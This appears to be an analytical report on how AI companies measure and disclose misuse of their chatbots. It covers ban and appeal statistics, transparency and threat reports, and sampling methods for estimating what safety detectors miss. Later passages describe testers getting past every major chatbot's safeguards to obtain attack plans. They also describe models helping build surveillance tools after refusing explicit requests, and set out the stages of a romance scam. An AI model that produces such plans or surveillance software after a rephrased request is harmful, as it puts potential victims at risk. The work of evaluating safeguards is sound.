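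Anthropic's page doesn't give a target for how many of its bans may be wrong, so readers can't check its appeal figures against one. If Anthropic had promised in advance that no more than 0.2% of its bans would be wrong, it would have allowed itself 22,800 mistakes in the latest period. The 42,000 overturned bans would then show that it had missed the target, unless more than 46% of them had been correct in the first place. No one would have to read any conversations to reach that conclusion.

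The argument also holds only if the overturned bans are among the bans counted, which outsiders can't check from the page. If Anthropic instead counts every reversal it makes between January and June, some will be reversals of bans from 2025, and many appeals from people banned in June 2026 will be decided too late to appear. Because bans are rising so quickly, this delay could have a large effect.

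A reversal also counts as a conceded mistake only if the original decision was wrong on the evidence the company had at the time. Suppose Anthropic bans someone who seems to be in an unsupported country, and the person wins the appeal by sending proof of address. Agarwal and colleagues would treat this as a new decision, not a conceded mistake, though the user would understandably call the ban wrongful.

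Mistakes can also stay hidden when a company wrongly rejects an appeal. In the EU, users of online platforms can take a dispute to an independent body. These bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. People who go that far probably have unusually strong cases, so one can't apply the 52% to ordinary rejected appeals. But the figure suggests that a company's own reviewers aren't a reliable final judge of its mistakes.

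### Why the jump in bans is hard to interpret

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. Misuse may well have grown, but more users, more sensitive detectors or a few operators opening thousands of accounts would also have raised the total. Similarly, the 37% fall in bans between the first two reporting periods is weak evidence that misuse fell by a similar amount.

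The stated grounds for enforcement changed too. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) also listed its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy. The latest total therefore includes bans for using Claude from unsupported regions, but the page doesn't count them separately. If there were nine million of them, for example, all other bans would have risen to 2.4 million, an increase of at least two-thirds but far less than eightfold.

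Appeals came to 3.5% of bans, almost the same as the 3.6% in the previous period. If most of the extra bans had hit automatically created accounts that their owners then abandoned, this share should have dropped sharply. Many of the extra bans therefore seem to have affected people who wanted their accounts back, unless the operators of fake accounts also automate their appeals. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, so either more of the appeals had merit or the reviewers became more lenient. A large batch of bans based on imprecise location data would explain both figures, but that is only a guess.

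None of the rows gives recall, because recall depends on the misuse that Anthropic didn't catch. Even if every ban had been for misuse, 11.4 million bans could cover nearly all of 12 million offending accounts or less than a quarter of 50 million. The total number of accounts is also missing, so readers can't calculate the share that Anthropic banned. Bans could rise while the detectors got worse, if the number of offenders grew fast enough.

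OpenAI's equivalent page, *Trust & transparency*, gives counts of government requests for user data and of child safety reports, but not of bans or appeals. An outsider therefore can't use it to calculate even a minimum number of wrongful bans.

### Child safety reports

Both companies publish the number of child sexual abuse reports they send to NCMEC. OpenAI's latest figures cover the same months as Anthropic's.

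| | Jan–June 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reports | 75,027 | 126,597 |
| OpenAI, pieces of content | 74,559 | 126,226 |
| Anthropic | 613 pieces of content | 15,079 reports |

OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT has far more users, and OpenAI's products have included a video generator, which creates opportunities for abuse that a text chatbot doesn't. The difference in reports therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's services attract eight times as much abuse per user, or that the company looks for abuse more carefully.

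The counts also don't measure the number of offenders. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that its total includes follow-up reports with more information about severe cases. Anthropic counted pieces of content until the end of 2025 and then switched to counting reports. This makes its figures harder to compare over time, though the effect may be small, since OpenAI's totals for content and reports are almost identical.

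Anthropic divides its latest total by how it found the material, which OpenAI's page does not. Of the 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from fingerprint matches with known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet in those databases, and 193 concerned other dangers to children, such as grooming or trafficking. (These add up to 14,825, and the page doesn't explain the other 254.)

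A match with a known image is strong evidence, so most of these reports probably contain few false alarms. Matching can't find new images, so detecting them depends on the classifier, and the 2,018 reports don't show how many it missed. Recall matters most for new images because someone who creates abuse material may be a greater danger to a child than someone who shares an old image.

The breakdown also helps to explain the growth. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when its page mentioned only fingerprint matching, and 5,005 in the second half, when the page also mentioned classifiers. In the first half of 2026, fingerprint matches alone accounted for 12,614 reports, about 20 times the entire total from a year earlier. Most of the growth must therefore have a cause other than the new classifiers, such as more users, more image uploads, larger databases or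 checks on more products.

NCMEC, an outside body, reviews companies' reports of child sexual exploitation and passes them on to the police, so it could in principle publish the share of each company's reports that turned out to be correct. That would be an independent measure of precision, which no one publishes for fraud or hacking. NCMEC couldn't measure recall this way, because companies don't send it the cases they miss.

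### Accuracy figures under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online services moderate content, requires more than these voluntary pages contain. According to the European Commission, companies have to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The standard template, which Agarwal and colleagues describe, covers accuracy, precision and recall, and the method used to calculate them. If companies reported all of this for misuse of their chatbots, outsiders would have most of the measures they need.

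So far, the law covers only part of that misuse. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists five services: ChatGPT, its search function, the catalog of custom versions called GPTs, a forum for developers and the video generator Sora 1. It doesn't list the API, the most likely route for automated scams. The data cover only users in the EU. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions and counts two actions over the same content separately, so the number of actions is not the number of people who broke the rules.

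Anthropic's report for May to December 2025 covers only some features of Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. Anthropic says the law's reporting template does not always suit such a service, which is fair, since the law was written more for posts and online platforms than for private conversations with a chatbot.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's written overview gives an error rate. OpenAI says that human oversight supplements its automated tools, Anthropic describes its classifiers, and both refer readers to spreadsheets for the data. Any accuracy figures in the spreadsheets would apply only to the services and features in scope.

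For 2024, OpenAI answered the question about accuracy and possible error in prose, without giving an error rate. It said that trained staff typically review the violations that can lead to an account's termination, and that experts check the staff's work. It added that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test.

The 42% refers to the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that summarizes a detector's precision and recall across all thresholds. A 42% improvement could be a rise from 0.20 to 0.28, which would still be poor, or from 0.65 to 0.92, which would be good. The figure shows that the new model did better than the old one on a test OpenAI chose, but not how often either model is wrong.

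Social media companies have already filled in the new template, with odd results. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first standardized reports from the eight largest platforms, which cover the second half of 2025. A selection of the platforms' own figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
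|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Because nearly all posts are harmless, Facebook can report an accuracy of 100% while missing almost half of the violations. An AI provider that published only its detector's accuracy would likewise reveal almost nothing about how much misuse it stops. In the invented example of 10,000 conversations, the detector was 98.6% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would have been 99% accurate.

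YouTube probably used an unusual definition when it reported a recall of 0.15% for user content. The figure would otherwise mean that its systems caught fewer than two in every thousand violations, and its recall for ads is almost perfect. Nobody can compare the 0.15% with TikTok's 93.8% without knowing what YouTube counted as a missed violation.

Trujillo and colleagues also checked the reports against a public EU database where platforms must record each moderation decision. YouTube's report gave about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database contained 170,000. The two numbers should roughly agree. A reader with only the report would have had no reason to doubt it, which is a good argument for asking AI providers for a second, more detailed record.

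The law also doesn't define accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. A company could define it as the share of decisions that it didn't overturn on appeal. By that definition, Anthropic's bans in early 2026 would be 99.63% accurate, and Anthropic could raise the figure to 100% by rejecting every appeal.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Law Society Gazette, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026). It is the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with additional duties, such as assessing how its service might spread illegal content.

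The Commission also gains powers to investigate how ChatGPT works, so it may be able to ask how OpenAI arrived at a figure. The same law has separate rules on researchers' access to data. The stricter tier doesn't cover Claude, since Anthropic calculated that its number of EU users was well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

### What threat reports add

Unlike transparency reports, which give totals without individual cases, threat reports describe cases but include few totals. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which here means illicitly training another model on Claude's answers. For a typical case, Anthropic describes who the users probably were, what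 they asked Claude to do and how it responded, often with technical traces that other companies can search for. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts.

The passages about failures are the most useful for judging safeguards. One case involved three accounts linked to Chinese police and state security bodies. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but when the user tried again, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". It also complied across many sessions in another part of the same operation, and no safeguard intervened.

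In a second case, Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it linked to Iranian security agencies. Claude had refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it had helped with many requests to build surveillance software. One result was a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool while it collected people's identities.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these two cases. They suggest that Claude is more likely to help when a request looks like ordinary programming and the harm lies in what the software is for. Outsiders can test for this weakness. But Anthropic doesn't say how many requests there were, what share Claude refused or how long the accounts were active before it banned them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the weakness affects a few surveillance projects or most of them.

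*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI's February threat report, gives a rare example of what can happen after a refusal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. A test of refusals would count this case as a success, even though the harm probably happened anyway. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back.

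Threat reports are a poor guide to how common different kinds of misuse are, since Anthropic says that its cases are not typical. Gaps in the reports are also hard to interpret. According to the September report, none of the cases used the newer Fable and Mythos models, except for one involving distillation. Stronger safeguards may be the reason, as Anthropic suggests for hacking, but offenders may also have preferred cheaper models, or investigators may not yet have found misuse of the newer ones.

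Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) come closer to publishing a dataset in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, then matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Anthropic published the resulting 13,873 observations as totals for each technique, without the conversations.

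About 69% of the accounts sought help developing tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network. Eighty percent misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which the company's EU report on Claude.ai doesn't describe. Someone building a hacking test set could use these shares to decide how many cases of each kind to include.

The 832 accounts are a small and unusual group. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in just six months of the same period, and Guru and colleagues chose these 832 because the company knew enough about what they had done. Phishing became 8.6% less frequent in the second half of the study, which could mean that attackers were losing interest in it or that the accounts investigated in that half were of a different kind.

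The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The risk scores draw on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so they couldn't serve as independent labels for testing those classifiers.

### One romance scam as test data

OpenAI's February report describes a scam it calls "Date Bait" in enough detail to show what a researcher could do with a published case. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, very likely based in Cambodia, that were defrauding men in Indonesia.

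The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service, then posted them on social media, targeting people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, people using ChatGPT and automated accounts continued the romance, then introduced a "mentor" who asked for payments for a series of "missions". Finally, the scammers invented a fee, took as much as the victim could pay and blocked him.

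A researcher could write test prompts for each stage: the advertisement, the receptionist's instructions, the mentor's messages and the final demand. The report includes parts of a real letter in which the scammers demand 20.5 million rupiah from a victim to correct a made-up data error. The researcher could use it as a model to generate a hundred similar letters in several languages. Harmless counterparts would also be easy to think of, such as advertisements for a real dating agency or a couple translating their messages to each other. This would be a better fraud test than most of the prompt lists because it would follow the steps of a real operation.

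But the researcher would have to invent most of the conversations. The report has only short, redacted excerpts, so it doesn't show how the scammers phrased most of their requests or what ChatGPT replied. The scammers probably didn't ask for a romance scam explicitly. OpenAI says they also wanted help updating a website, analyzing accounts and translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A detector would have to process these normal office tasks along with the fraud, and the researcher would have to guess how much of each to include in a generated test.

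Some of the real requests may have been much easier to spot than anything a researcher would write. In a few cases, users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Few researchers would include such a request in a test set, so a detector that caught only these users would look useless in a generated test, even though it might stop a real operation.

The report also leaves out how the safeguards performed. It doesn't give the number of accounts, when a detector first flagged one, how many requests ChatGPT refused or how investigators linked the accounts, so readers can't tell how quickly OpenAI stopped the scam. They also can't tell how many honest dating agencies the same detectors flagged. The damage is uncertain too, because OpenAI couldn't verify the scammers' own messages, which suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once and making thousands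 of dollars a day.

A test based on published cases would also tend to overestimate the safeguards of the company that published them. Anthropic says it used lessons from each of its cases to strengthen its safeguards, and OpenAI presumably does much the same, so their detectors should do well on close imitations of those cases. The test would be fairer for another company's detector, at least until the report ended up in that detector's training data.

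### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large American providers publish less about misuse of their AI models. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared several companies' reporting. It listed one relevant report from Google, published in January 2025, on how scammers and state-linked groups had tried to misuse Gemini. Meta issued quarterly reports about its social networks but none about its most advanced AI models. xAI had said it aimed to be publicly transparent about risk management, but not whether it would report on misuse. The comparison is now a year old, so some of this may have changed.

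The institute didn't assess Microsoft, which publishes research on attackers in general. For example, a July 2026 Microsoft report, which Anthropic's September report refers to, describes how attackers stole data and spread malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Such research helps people defend themselves against a particular group, but it doesn't describe how people misuse Microsoft's own AI services.

Companies also tell each other things that they don't tell the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it probably excludes ordinary phishing. The institute found it unclear how the agreement works in practice. In China, rules from 2023 require providers to report users' misuse to the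 authorities, so the government may hold records that the public doesn't have.

These differences make it risky to compare companies by what they disclose. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans don't show that its platform is misused more than a competitor's. A competitor that publishes no figure may have banned just as many accounts, or may not have looked for misuse at all.

### A few figures that would help

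The idea that AI companies should publish better reports is not new. When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that companies should explain, for each kind of harm, how they define and detect it, how often it occurs and how well their enforcement works. Agarwal and colleagues have since drawn up a more technical list, which covers moderation decisions and a company's stated targets. Combining the two and adding what the threat reports lack gives a fairly short set of additions:

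| Added figure | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Bans by reason, with region bans separate | Whether bans for misuse rose or only other bans |
| Appeals and reversals for the bans of one period, with the reason for each reversal | A reliable minimum for wrongful bans |
| Errors in a random sample of bans, with the sample size | Precision, including for people who never appealed |
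| Accounts banned only after an outside tip or a manual investigation | A maximum for the detectors' recall |
| Misuse in a random sample of unflagged activity, with the sample size | Estimates of prevalence and recall |
| A target for wrongful bans, set in advance | Whether the company met its own standard |
| For each threat case, the dates of the first violation, first flag and ban | How long the safeguards took to work |

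The fourth row probably offers the most information for the effort, because companies should already have the records. Suppose a provider's detectors led to correct bans of 100,000 accounts for fraud in six months, and tips from banks, police and victims led to bans of another 25,000 that the detectors had missed. The detectors' recall is then at most 100,000 out of 125,000, or 80%.

The real figure could be much lower than the maximum, and if there were few tips, the maximum would be close to 100% even for a bad detector. But the provider couldn't dismiss the maximum by saying that the tips were unrepresentative. The provider would have to count every route by which it bans fraudsters, or the maximum would come out too low.

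A company could try to make itself look better by setting a target for wrongful bans that is too generous to miss, or by rejecting more appeals so that fewer mistakes come to light. To address the first problem, Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish their internal target and explain any change to it. The random sample of bans is the best protection against the second, because it doesn't depend on who appeals or who wins. It works especially well if someone outside the company checks the reviewers' decisions.

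The random sample of unflagged activity is the most expensive and intrusive item. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a small sample is enough and that AI can do much of the sorting. This is reasonable for common problems, such as bad medical advice, but a small sample may contain no cases of rare misuse. If one conversation in 10,000 is a missed scam, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including none.

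## How many labeled cases does it take to learn what a detector misses?

To measure recall, a provider has to label conversations that its detectors didn't flag. How many it needs to label depends mainly on how rare misuse is. In a hypothetical service that handles a million conversations, 100 are misuse, a prevalence of 0.01%. The service's detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it catches 90 cases, misses 10 and raises about 1,000 false alarms.

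Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged conversations, about 8%, are misuse, even though both rates sound excellent.

### How prevalence changes precision

Now suppose someone tests the same detector on 1,000 cases of misuse and 1,000 legitimate conversations. It catches 900 and raises one false alarm, so its precision is 99.9%. The detector is no better than before, but it has far fewer legitimate conversations to get wrong. For any prevalence, the formula is:

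precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

| Prevalence | Precision of the invented detector |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 8% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 8% |
| 0.001% | 0.9% |

Some researchers now correct for this. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%, which it presents as realistic. But it takes that figure from the papers behind ToxicChat and WildChat, whose labels mostly miss fraud. If fraud makes up 0.01% of a provider's traffic, precision calculated at 8% prevalence is still far too high.

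*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that are hijacked or behaving abnormally. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in something it reads, so this isn't quite misuse by the user, but the same arithmetic applies. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

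They then tested their own detectors, one of which caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions. That works out to a precision of 80% on the test data, which was about half attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, precision would be 7.6%, and at 0.1% it would be 0.4%.

Precision also depends on the kind of legitimate use. The same detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless ones that were deliberately difficult. At 2% prevalence, its precision would therefore be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. A phishing detector would similarly do worse at a company that sells security training than at one that sells shoes.

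### Ten cases among almost a million

Measuring recall takes many more labeled conversations than measuring precision, because the ten missed cases lie among 998,910 unflagged conversations. The miss rate, the share of unflagged conversations that are misuse, is about 1 in 100,000.

Even a large random sample will often contain no missed cases, but finding none still limits how high the miss rate can plausibly be. If the miss rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations contain no misuse is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate reasonably consistent with finding none is the p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the highest plausible miss rate is about 3/n.

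This is the rule of three. If n random cases contain no events, the upper 95% confidence limit for the event's rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It credits the formula to Hanley and gives it for samples of more than 30.

In the invented example, the rule gives these limits if the reviewers find no misuse:

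| Unflagged conversations labeled | Highest plausible miss rate | Missed cases, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | about 3,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 30 | 75% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90% |

Bounding the miss rate at 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 labels. At one minute per conversation, that is 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. Even that many labels will probably be too few, because the true miss rate in the example is 1 in 100,000 and the sample will usually contain about three missed cases. If the reviewers find three, they can conclude only that the detector missed at most about 25 cases and that its recall is at least about 78%.

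Measuring the miss rate precisely takes more labels than putting a limit on it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates that a platform would need 95,941 random labels to estimate a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% of its true value. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the paper's formula gives about 9.6 million, which is more conversations than the invented service has.

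The number of labels needed depends on how rare the missed cases are and hardly at all on the size of the service. Labeling 300,000 conversations means reading only 0.03% of them at a company with a billion, but a small provider might have to read a third of its users' chats to label that many. The largest providers are therefore in the best position to measure recall.

The conversations also have to be drawn randomly and independently. Reading all 300,000 conversations from 3,000 accounts would reveal much less, because a detector that misses one of a fraudster's conversations will probably miss the others too.

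Facebook has faced the same problem with posts that its automated systems leave up. According to *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020), the company could label only about 1,000 items a day for each group of rules. When between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 items broke the rules, reviewers found none on many days, so Facebook reported an upper limit on the violation rate. Pooling 30 days of labels gave it about 30,000, but pooling over a longer period could have hidden a sudden rise in violations.

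### Sampling where a second detector is suspicious

Reviewers can find more missed cases by sampling more heavily from conversations that a second detector marks as suspicious. Suppose it marks 10,000 of the unflagged conversations, including eight of the ten missed cases. If reviewers label 5,000 of the marked conversations and 5,000 of the other 988,910 unflagged ones, they should find about four missed cases in the first group, whereas a purely random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none.

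They then have to reweight the results, or the miss rate will look much too high. They read half of the suspicious group, so each case found there counts as two. They read only 1 in 198 of the rest, so each case found there counts as 198. The reweighted estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions.

The estimate from any single sample can still be far off. About 99% of the time, the reviewers will find neither of the two cases in the larger group and will estimate around eight missed cases. Otherwise they will find one, and the estimate will jump to more than 200. The rule of three also still applies to the larger group, so if they read 5,000 of its conversations and find nothing, they can't rule out that it contains almost 600 missed cases. So although weighted sampling is a good way to discover failures, it provides only weak evidence that few remain.

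Large platforms have used such methods for years. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes a version at YouTube. At Pinterest, the chance that reviewers see an item depends on its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small minimum so that every item has some chance of review. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label.

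Sampling can favor high-risk items too heavily. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the risk score to the fourth power increased violations from 1.9% to 20% of the sample but almost tripled the margin of error, because a few items with very large weights, like the case that counts as 198, dominated the result. Making the risk score much less accurate introduced almost no bias but widened the margin of error by 63%. The second detector can therefore be mediocre, as long as every conversation has a known chance of selection and the labels are right.

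The benefit varies a lot. Wei and colleagues grouped Reddit comments by risk score and sampled from each group, which cut the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined this kind of grouping with weighting inside each group. On one set of handwritten digits, the average squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On another set, weighting alone worked better than the combination.

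None of these tests involved anything as rare as the missed cases in the invented example. Personal attacks made up between 1.5% and 7% of the Reddit comments, and the most accurate classifier that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested was wrong 0.44% of the time, which is 440 times the miss rate in the example. How well the methods work on very rare misuse will depend on whether the second detector catches what the first one misses. If both miss polite requests for phishing emails, the extra reading will be spent mostly on the wrong cases.

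### Estimating from the overlap of two detectors

Another method estimates how many cases both detectors missed without reading any conversations that both passed. Suppose the second detector works independently and catches 60 of the 100 cases. If the first detector catches 90% of all misuse, it should also catch about 90% of those 60, or 54. A provider that doesn't know the first detector's recall can work backward by confirming the 60 cases, counting the 54 that the first detector also flagged, and estimating that detector's recall at 90%. Since the first detector caught 90 cases in total, the estimate for all misuse is 90 ÷ 0.9, or 100 cases. The two detectors found 96 different cases between them, which leaves an estimated four that neither caught.

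If the second detector also raises about 1,000 false alarms, the reviewers need about 2,000 labels instead of 300,000. The recall estimate is still rough because it rests on 60 cases. Allowing only for chance, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

Researchers call this capture–recapture, because ecologists use it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a version for two quality inspectors, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites a study that used it to estimate how many patients a cancer registry had missed.

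The weakness of this method is that it assumes the two detectors catch cases independently of each other. If the million conversations contained another 100 fraud requests, worded so innocently that neither detector flagged any of them, the reviewers would see the same 90, 60 and 54 cases and would again estimate a recall of 90%, although the true figure would be 45%. Detectors that learned from similar data are likely to share blind spots, so the method will usually overestimate their recall. It can also underestimate recall if the two detectors specialize in different kinds of misuse and so rarely overlap.

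Fraud reports from banks would make a better second list than another text detector's flags, since banks detect fraud from missing money rather than the wording of prompts. The reports still wouldn't be fully independent of the first detector, because a large scam is more likely both to reach a bank and to trigger a detector.

### The audit of *sharetrawl*

*sharetrawl*, the collection of shared chats, has a published audit of missed cases. A cheap first model had rejected 151,783 conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8 had flagged 14,998 of the rest. When Claude scored 2,000 of the rejected conversations, it flagged one.

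That is a miss rate of 0.05%, or about 76 missed conversations among the 151,783. With a single case to go on, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% upper limit is 429. The first model's recall is therefore about 14,998 out of 15,074, or 99.5%, and at worst 14,998 out of 15,427, or 97.2%. (This assumes that the maintainers chose the 2,000 at random.)

Two thousand labels were enough only because flagged conversations are common in this dataset, at 6%. In the invented example, the same audit result of one missed case in 2,000 would imply about 500 missed cases in total and a recall of only 15%. An audit's miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the detector caught.

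The audit is also much weaker for rare categories. Only 326 conversations are labeled as being about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. Even if the one missed conversation was about something else, the rule of three allows up to 228 missed conversations on these topics, so recall for them could be as low as 59%. For cyber, which has 483 labeled conversations, recall could be as low as 68%.

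All these recall figures measure how well the first model agrees with Claude. If Claude recognized only 80% of the harmful conversations, the two models together could catch at most 80%, and the audit results could be the same. People would have to label some of the rejected conversations to find out how many harmful ones Claude misses, and they would need a much larger sample than 2,000 to learn anything useful about weapons or hacking.

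### When labels are wrong

The invented example has so far assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they wrongly label 1% of legitimate conversations as misuse. If they labeled all million conversations, they would record about 10,000 false cases along with the 100 real ones. Prevalence would appear to be 1.01% instead of 0.01%, and about 99% of the conversations labeled as misuse would be legitimate.

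The effect on recall is just as bad. In a sample of 300,000 unflagged conversations, the reviewers would report about 3,000 missed cases, but only three would be real. Scaled up to all unflagged conversations, that count becomes about 10,000, so a detector that catches 90% of misuse would appear to catch about 1%.

Missed cases distort a prevalence estimate much less than false positives do. If the reviewers overlooked a tenth of the misuse but had no false positives, they would estimate the prevalence at 0.009% instead of 0.01%. Pinterest therefore tries hardest to reduce false positives in its labels. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeling false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false.

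In theory, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, can remove these errors from the measured prevalence. It subtracts the labelers' false positive rate and divides the result by their recall minus their false positive rate. In the example, this gives the correct 0.01% if the reviewers' false positive rate is known to be exactly 1%. But if the provider believes the rate is 1.01%, the corrected prevalence is about zero, and if it believes the rate is 0.99%, the corrected prevalence is double the true value. Estimating the rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 3.8 million legitimate conversations with labels known to be correct.

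Checking the positives again is far more practical. If a second reviewer reread the roughly 3,000 supposed cases and made errors independently of the first, only about 30 false positives would remain, and a third reading would remove nearly all of those. However, Pinterest's experts typically find that the labelers' false positives are borderline material, which is likely to mislead the next reviewer too. For example, all three reviewers could label a security trainer's request for a phishing email as misuse.

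Language models have made large numbers of labels affordable. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day at about 95% less than the cost of human review, so it could produce 300,000 labels in less than a day. But Wei and colleagues argue that an unbiased estimate needs human labels, because classifiers also make errors. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points lower than a single trained human reviewer's on one Pinterest policy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 8 points higher on another. A provider that switched labeling models could therefore report a change in its detector's recall even if the detector hadn't changed.

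## Which safety claims can outsiders check today?

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for something harmful and see whether it refuses. Finding out how much misuse a provider misses might require hundreds of thousands of labeled conversations from inside the company. Most of providers' safety claims fall between these two in difficulty. The five claims below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

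### The model refuses certain requests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the four most used chatbot platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). It released the results in November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios, which the agency chose after talking to experts: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. Its testers worked covertly, which matters because a provider can set different refusal boundaries for different accounts.

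The safeguards on every platform reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The testers got past them each time with common techniques, and every platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check the parts of the plans that it could safely validate, and judged all four plans sufficient to carry out an attack. GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Company officials generally told GAO that they would continue to improve safety.

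One successful attempt disproves the claim that a model will not help anyone plan an attack. GAO's results table labels the platforms A to D instead of naming them, but this hardly affects the main finding, since all four produced a plan. Readers can't tell whose chatbot gave the most detail. The test couldn't support a ranking anyway, because GAO tried only one of the two scenarios on each platform.

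The results are still compatible with the weaker claim that the models usually refuse direct requests. GAO's table has a single row for whether a platform refused, removed information or suspended an account, so it doesn't show how often the testers were refused.

Testers need a fixed set of requests to measure how often a model refuses. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test of ten chatbots in November and December 2025, in which simulated users planned school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of their responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped every time, while Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged it about 5% of the time on average.

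Yet Claude was also one of the four platforms that gave GAO an attack plan a few months later. GAO may have tested a newer version, but a good average score on test conversations is evidently a poor guide to what a determined user can get.

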